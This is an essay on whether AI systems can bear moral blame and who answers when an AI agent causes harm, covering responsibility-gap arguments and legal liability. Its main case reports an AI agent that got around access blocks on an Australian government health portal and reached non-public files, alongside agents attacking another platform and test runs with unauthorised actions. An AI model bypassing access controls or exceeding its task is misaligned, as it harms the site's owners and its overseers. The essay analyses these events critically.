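| Schmitz and Bryson | Lasting aversions that nobody can remove, and the ability to negotiate rules | Arguably some of the second, but not the first |
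| Korsgaard | The system stops itself because it judges that it ought to | Models sometimes say that they do this, which proves little |
| List | Choices that we cannot explain as well in any other way, and a grasp of moral reasons | A plausible case for choice, and much less agreement about moral reasons |
| Matthias | A refusal that comes from the system's own reasoning and values | Many refusals, but mostly ones that developers taught |

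Researchers can ask a language model about its motives, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee that leaves a banana for its companion. But the model has learned from millions of human apologies and confessions, so it could produce a moving account of its conscience without having one.

Researchers can, however, change a model's internal states far more precisely than they can change an ape's. List says that a mental state causes an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would have happened with it in similar circumstances. Suppose researchers found the state that represents that an answer would deceive the customer. They could weaken the state and see whether the chatbot lied more, then strengthen it and see whether the chatbot checked the database. They would have to repeat this in situations unlike any in the chatbot's training, and in situations where a lie would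 get it a better score. If the chatbot's conduct changed in the right way throughout, it would be responding to a moral reason, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza require. This result would not satisfy Leo XIV, and Keshet would still ask whether the reason meant anything to the chatbot, but it would be much better evidence than the chatbot's statements about itself.

### Blame for something that cannot suffer

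Suppose a later chatbot passed all these tests, knew that its answer might put the customer in hospital, gave it anyway to finish sooner, and felt nothing. It would be a moral agent without being a moral patient, unless something other than feeling gave it moral status. Companies may already be like this, though they depend on staff who can suffer.

Schmitz and Bryson write that a bureaucracy needs staff who respond to penalties, but does not strictly need them to be moral patients. They add that in people this response depends on being able to suffer, which is also a common reason for counting someone as a moral patient. As the man with the pill shows, responsibility does not require a fear of penalties. If it did, it might be hard to separate from moral status.

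Part of blaming someone would still make sense. The customer could demand to know why the chatbot lied. If the chatbot could see that finishing sooner was a bad reason, it could admit this and act differently next time. In Shoemaker's terms, it would be answerable. But people who blame someone often also want her to feel guilty and think that she deserves to. A chatbot without feelings could not feel guilt, and nothing could harm it enough to count as what it deserved.

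Kant would not have separated being morally responsible from being owed respect. For him, a machine that could act on the moral law would be an end in itself whether or not it felt anything. It is hard to say what people would owe such a machine if it had no feelings. On Korsgaard's account, people who demand respect want others to care about what is good for them, and nothing would be good or bad for this machine. Perhaps it could claim a hearing before anyone condemned it. A company might want a worker that has duties to everyone and is owed almost nothing, but it would have built a slave if the machine did have feelings.

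Punishing the chatbot makes even less sense than blaming it. People punish to deter, to protect others, to reform offenders, or to give them what they deserve. The chatbot has no lasting aversions that punishment could use, and it cannot suffer. The pharmacy could protect its customers by switching the chatbot off, or improve it by retraining, but it would do the same with a faulty program that nobody thought was guilty.

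It is also unclear what to punish. If one of ten thousand running copies of the model lies, ending that conversation achieves almost nothing, while deleting the model also removes the copies that told the truth. Punishing the whole model makes sense only if all the copies would have lied in the same circumstances, much as one might blame a company for a policy that any of its clerks would have followed.

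Retraining also shows how far present systems are from being able to take blame. When the customer complains and an engineer uses her complaint to adjust the model, the engineer has responded to her, not the chatbot. To respond itself, the chatbot would have to remember what she said and treat it as a reason to check the database next time.

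## Who answers when an artificial agent causes harm

When a boiler explodes, people ask whether the manufacturer built it badly or the owner neglected it. If today's AI systems, like boilers, cannot take blame, we could look for the person at fault in the same way. Some philosophers doubt that this will always work, because a machine that learns and plans its own actions may cause harm that its makers and owners could neither predict nor prevent.

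### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised this problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does because she can know how it will behave if she follows the manual. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its programmers nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias thought we would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

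In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it into battle did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought people can fight a war justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths. Since he believed no one would be responsible in this case, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

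The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. When a machine learns and works out its own steps, the people who made it and use it may lack this control or knowledge.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause, although somebody should be.

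There is a responsibility gap only when nobody is responsible "although somebody should be". When lightning kills a walker, there is no gap, because nobody should be responsible. Sparrow's case seems different because a human pilot who bombed the soldiers would be a war criminal.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. An "agent" here is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser and plan its own steps towards a goal. The term does not imply moral agency. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it went to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When some of its requests were blocked, it got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent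 had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, after some of them had attacked Hugging Face, an American AI platform, in July. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery on 11 August, and another 30 before OpenAI told the government. OpenAI emailed the news to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The government was slow too. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

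On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and said the company's response "was not good enough" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had contacted their technical counterparts rather than ministers.

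There is no responsibility gap in the delay, because people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the government that day. Their reasons for waiting a month may make them less blameworthy, but they don't remove responsibility. The argument for a gap can apply only to the breach, which nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended.

### Control over a kind of harm

Suppose a man knows his dog bites and lets it off the lead in a crowded park. He cannot predict which child it will bite, and he cannot stop it once it is running. He is still responsible for the bite, because he knew what kind of harm the dog might do and could have kept it on the lead. So a person can be responsible for a harm even if he could only have prevented it well beforehand and foresaw it only in general terms.

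This weakens the claim that people who make and use learning machines lack the control or knowledge needed for responsibility. In "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps" (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur, and argues that no plausible account makes this clear.

The same doubt arises about the Medicare breach. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. Dana McKay, who works in the same field, adds that developers program these models to overcome obstacles. The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If the staff who ran it knew all this, they were in much the same position as the dog's owner.

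It is harder to say how likely a breach should have seemed to OpenAI in June. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The institute reported this months after the breach, so we can't use it to judge what OpenAI should have expected. But ignorance is now a poor excuse for any company that gives a similar agent free access to the internet.

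The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) says you may as well blame a bullet for a shooting as blame an AI for the harm it causes. The column was responding to OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend", which is also quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The column is right that this is a weak excuse. But unlike a bullet, which goes where someone points the gun, the agent worked out its own way around the blocks. Its tendency to do so came from its training, so the people who trained it may be at fault as well as those who gave it the task.

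In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, but by questioning the argument's narrow definition of responsibility. He describes responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. Even where blame does not fit, we can ask engineers to explain their decisions, and we can correct a machine or stop using it. Asking engineers to explain their decisions does hold them responsible, but correcting a machine holds no one responsible, any more than fixing other faulty software does.

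Careful people sometimes cause harm that nobody could have expected. Suppose a hospital tests an AI system for years, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors, and uses it exactly as its makers advise. The system then kills a patient by making a kind of error that no one had seen before. Königs asks why we should worry if nobody is responsible for such a death. When a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van, we call it a terrible accident and do not look for someone to blame.

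Sparrow could answer that the weapon in his example did something that would be a war crime if a pilot did it. But if the machine cannot be responsible, its attack is not a crime and is more like the accident than a murder with no murderer. We feel a responsibility gap partly because the machine behaves like someone who could be guilty. The patient's family may accept this argument and still want somebody to explain why he died.

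### Answering without being at fault

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. He is not to blame, but he has to answer for what happened in a way that a bystander does not.

In "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022), Maximilian Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and argues that people can close them by taking responsibility. A patient can make it permissible for a surgeon to operate on her simply by consenting. Kiener thinks someone can similarly make herself answerable for what an AI system does by declaring that she will answer for it, even after the harm has happened.

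He rejects the stronger proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. He seems right, because a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's theft does not become a thief by offering. She could much more plausibly take on a duty to explain and apologise.

Kiener's proposal closes the gap only where somebody is willing to take responsibility. If a company became answerable only by choosing to be, it could decide what to answer for and when. Kwon's apology is a doubtful example of taking responsibility voluntarily. He told the inquiry that the breach should not have happened and answered questions about it, but only after the prime minister had made the breach public, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

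In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a form of oversight in which nobody has to volunteer to answer for the harm an agent causes. They consider a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour for her. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looked only at overall patterns, she might notice too late that the agent had been turning away a student who needed her help. They think she should decide beforehand what the agent may do, what it must take into account and when it must stop and ask her, then read its records and improve her instructions.

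They argue that she is answerable for the agent's mistakes even if she does all this well:

1. People have a duty to guard against the kinds of harm that their role may cause, as drivers must guard against collisions.
2. For someone who runs an AI agent, guarding against harm consists in setting its instructions, checking what it did and revising them.
3. So she has an opportunity to take precautions, even against a particular harm that she cannot foresee.
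4. That opportunity is enough to make her answerable if a harm of this kind occurs, whether or not she was at fault.

They call this strict moral answerability, after the legal offences that people can commit without intending harm or being careless. It conflicts with the assumption that responsibility always requires control and knowledge of the particular harm. But a person who is answerable is blameworthy only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The research leader might justify what happened by showing, for example, that the agent was right to put an urgent deadline before the student. Or she might have an excuse, if her instructions had a flaw that she could not reasonably have noticed.

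David Shoemaker, who distinguished answerability from other kinds of responsibility, would object that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it. If the research leader's instructions were faultless and the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such chance. Kiener's reply, which Baum and colleagues adopt, is that taking precautions against a type of harm is itself a response to the reasons against it. For example, a driver who has her brakes checked is already responding to the reasons not to hit anyone.

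This reply works for the kinds of harm that someone's role requires her to guard against, but not for a kind of harm that nobody had imagined, because no one could have taken precautions against it. Baum and colleagues accept that people need not answer for harm outside their role. The hospital in the example has to answer for the patient's death because guarding against fatal errors is part of its role, but it may have a complete excuse. His family would then get an explanation but have nobody to blame. If nobody did anything wrong, the family can fairly ask the hospital only for an explanation and compensation.

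OpenAI had both built the agent and set it to work. Baum and colleagues hold that the user answers for poor instructions or careless checking, and that the provider answers if the system cannot follow good instructions. Each can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. If OpenAI's staff did not tell the agent to stop when a website refused access, they set the task badly. If they did and the agent ignored them, the company had built a system that its own staff could not direct. Whether or not they gave that instruction, they took almost eight weeks to notice the problem.

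On this account, the people whose interests are at stake are entitled to demand an answer. Services Australia, which runs the portal, could not demand one while it knew nothing about the breach, so OpenAI's month of silence was a wrong in its own right. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found out if OpenAI had not written.

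Baum and colleagues also hold that if people cannot properly oversee a system, they should not use it yet. OpenAI acted in this spirit when it dropped the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Live Science that the model had not met the company's standard for staying within the scope of its tasks. Companies might only pretend to oversee their systems, keeping written instructions and inspection records that nobody uses. Baum and colleagues say their framework makes such pretence easier to spot, but admit that it does not prevent it.

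### Gaps worth having

John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. Suppose two patients with equally strong claims need the last bed in intensive care. Whichever the doctor chooses, she fails the other, and she may feel guilty for years. In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), Danaher argues that leaving some such choices to machines can spare people a burden that does them no good.

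The burden may only move to the managers who choose the machine and the rule it follows. They would at least decide in advance and without knowing the patients, which is easier to bear. But Danaher's argument does not apply to the Medicare breach. OpenAI did not face a tragic choice, and little would have been lost if its agent had given up on the portal at the first refusal.

### Who has something to lose

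In "Find the Gap" (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant say they think philosophers have mislocated the responsibility gap. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people often do not know why they act as they do and have less control over themselves than they suppose. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, humans would have little responsibility for their own actions.

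Vallor and Vierkant favour accounts on which we hold people responsible partly to help them become better agents. Suppose a woman snaps at her brother because she is tired, but doesn't realise that this is why. He tells her that she has hurt him, and next time she is more careful. This works because she is vulnerable to him. She needs his affection, and his anger hurts her. An AI system can harm him, but he cannot hurt it in return. Vallor and Vierkant argue that this unequal vulnerability is the real responsibility gap.

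In the Medicare case, government staff spent days investigating and took the portal offline, while the agent had nothing to lose. A very rich company is also less vulnerable than most of those it may harm. Walsh has said that fines will not deter such companies and that their executives should face criminal liability.

Vallor and Vierkant explain why the people who answer for a machine should be vulnerable to blame. But the most vulnerable person in a technology company is often a junior engineer, who would be an easy scapegoat because she has much to lose and little power. To decide which of them should answer, we still have to ask who could have prevented the harm.

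The table applies each position to the breach. OpenAI filled all three human roles, though probably with different members of staff.

| Position | The agent | Those who built it | Those who gave it the task | Those who should have watched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias and Sparrow | Not responsible | Not responsible if they could not have predicted the breach | Not responsible if they could not have predicted the breach | Responsible only if they could have stopped it |
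| Königs | Not responsible | Responsible if they knew it might get around blocks | Responsible if they knew this and gave it free access to the internet | Responsible if they were careless |
| Tigard | People can correct it or switch it off | Should explain its training | Should explain the task and the access they gave it | Should explain the 54 days |
| Kiener (2022) | Cannot take responsibility | Can make themselves answerable | Can make themselves answerable | Can make themselves answerable |
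| Baum and colleagues | Not answerable | Answerable if it could not follow good instructions | Answerable even if they did nothing wrong | Answerable for how they checked its records |
| Danaher | Not responsible | No tragic choice, so no reason to welcome a gap | The same | The same |
| Vallor and Vierkant | Has nothing to lose | Should be open to the demands of those they harm | The same | The same |

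In most commercial uses, different organisations would fill these roles. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that whoever can refuse a request or a piece of advice is responsible for accepting it. The language model recommends an action, but the program that carries it out could have declined, so responsibility moves to that program and finally to its owner.

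The rule works well for a company that follows bad advice from a model it uses. But Burgess also says that the tools an agent uses are responsible for granting it access. If that applied to websites, Services Australia would be responsible for letting the agent in. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. That is sensible advice, but a householder with a weak lock is not responsible for a burglary. Burgess reduces this problem by giving the agent's owner ultimate responsibility, including for cleaning up any mess that affects third parties.

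### What the law can decide

Criminal law has something close to a responsibility gap. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data fits AI agents badly. An agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the required intention or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody had told it to do.

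Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel, mert az OpenAI ágensének betörése a mai törvények* (2026), a Hungarian report that relies on Australian news media, says that OpenAI probably committed no crime under present law, and that the federal police did not open a case because nobody had made a formal complaint. The company also had no clear legal duty to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying victims was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

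In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require companies to report such incidents and would set up a regulator with the power to impose penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a further suggestion, a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop an AI model they are responsible for developing from doing something harmful, if the model then does so.

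Australia already has an offence of this form for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. A similar offence would suit AI agents because a court would not have to find that the machine had a guilty mind or that anyone at the company knew about the particular break-in. The court would ask what the company had done beforehand, as we do with the dog's owner. So far the government has agreed only to consider the idea, and a Greens senator has complained that ministers always do no more than consider the toughest measures.

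Civil law, which deals with compensation, has moved further. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that another party shares the fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This last defence is half of the argument for a responsibility gap.

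The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer harm have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link if the technology is too complex for them to prove it and their claim is likely to be true. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from their own later updates. In most member states, they can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

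The directive would not have helped Services Australia even if the agency had been in Europe. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their property or private data, and does not cover a public body's cost of investigating a break-in.

Neither law depends on whether machines have minds. An airline has to pay if its pilot carelessly damages a hangar, even though the pilot is a moral agent. Similarly, a manufacturer could be liable for what its AI system did even if the system were conscious, or fully responsible itself. Legislators choose who pays by considering who can prevent harm, who can afford to compensate victims and who profits from the activity.

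In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids public authorities to recognise AI as a legal person. The same ban covers animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather. The list reflects a decision about who can hold rights in court, because its items have too little in common for it to rest on a theory of what they are. Utah can protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons, and it could do the same for an AI system that proved able to suffer.

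House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient", deny them legal personhood and make people and companies liable for harm the systems cause. The declaration would not affect whether AI systems can feel, and the liability rules would work just as well without it.

### Legal personhood for machines

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law. Like the legal personhood of companies, this status would not imply dignity. It could be limited to owning money, making contracts, and suing or being sued.

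The main attraction of holding an agent itself liable is that victims would know whom to sue. Several companies may have supplied the model, the program around it and the tools, and each may blame the others. If the agent had its own funds or insurance, a victim could claim against it directly and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Burgess suggests extending responsibility to agents where tracing it back to people becomes impractical. He imagines that the law might treat them first as artefacts, then like minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

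In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue instead that advanced systems with goals of their own would have more reason to cooperate with humans if they could own property and enforce contracts. Their argument is about avoiding conflict with such systems, if anyone builds them, so it gives us little reason to treat an agent that looks up medicine spending as a legal person.

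Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in "Of, for, and by the People" (2017) that companies could use artificial persons to avoid liability. Suppose a company earns £50 million a year from an agent and registers the agent as a legal person with £1 million in assets. If the agent causes £20 million of damage and is the only one liable, the victims receive £1 million and the company keeps its profits. Companies already do something similar with subsidiaries, and courts only occasionally make the parent company pay.

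Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the agent to carry enough insurance and keeping its owner liable as well, but personhood would then add very little. Many countries already require car owners to carry insurance for people they might injure, without making cars legal persons. Where an agent has an identifiable owner, compulsory insurance and a clear rule about whom to sue would give victims the same protection at less risk.

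The case for personhood is stronger when no owner can be found. An agent might earn money and use it to rent the computers it runs on, long after its developer has gone out of business. Victims would have nobody to sue except the agent. Even so, a court would mainly need the power to take the agent's money and shut it down. Admiralty courts have long been able to seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused, without deciding whether the ship did anything wrong.
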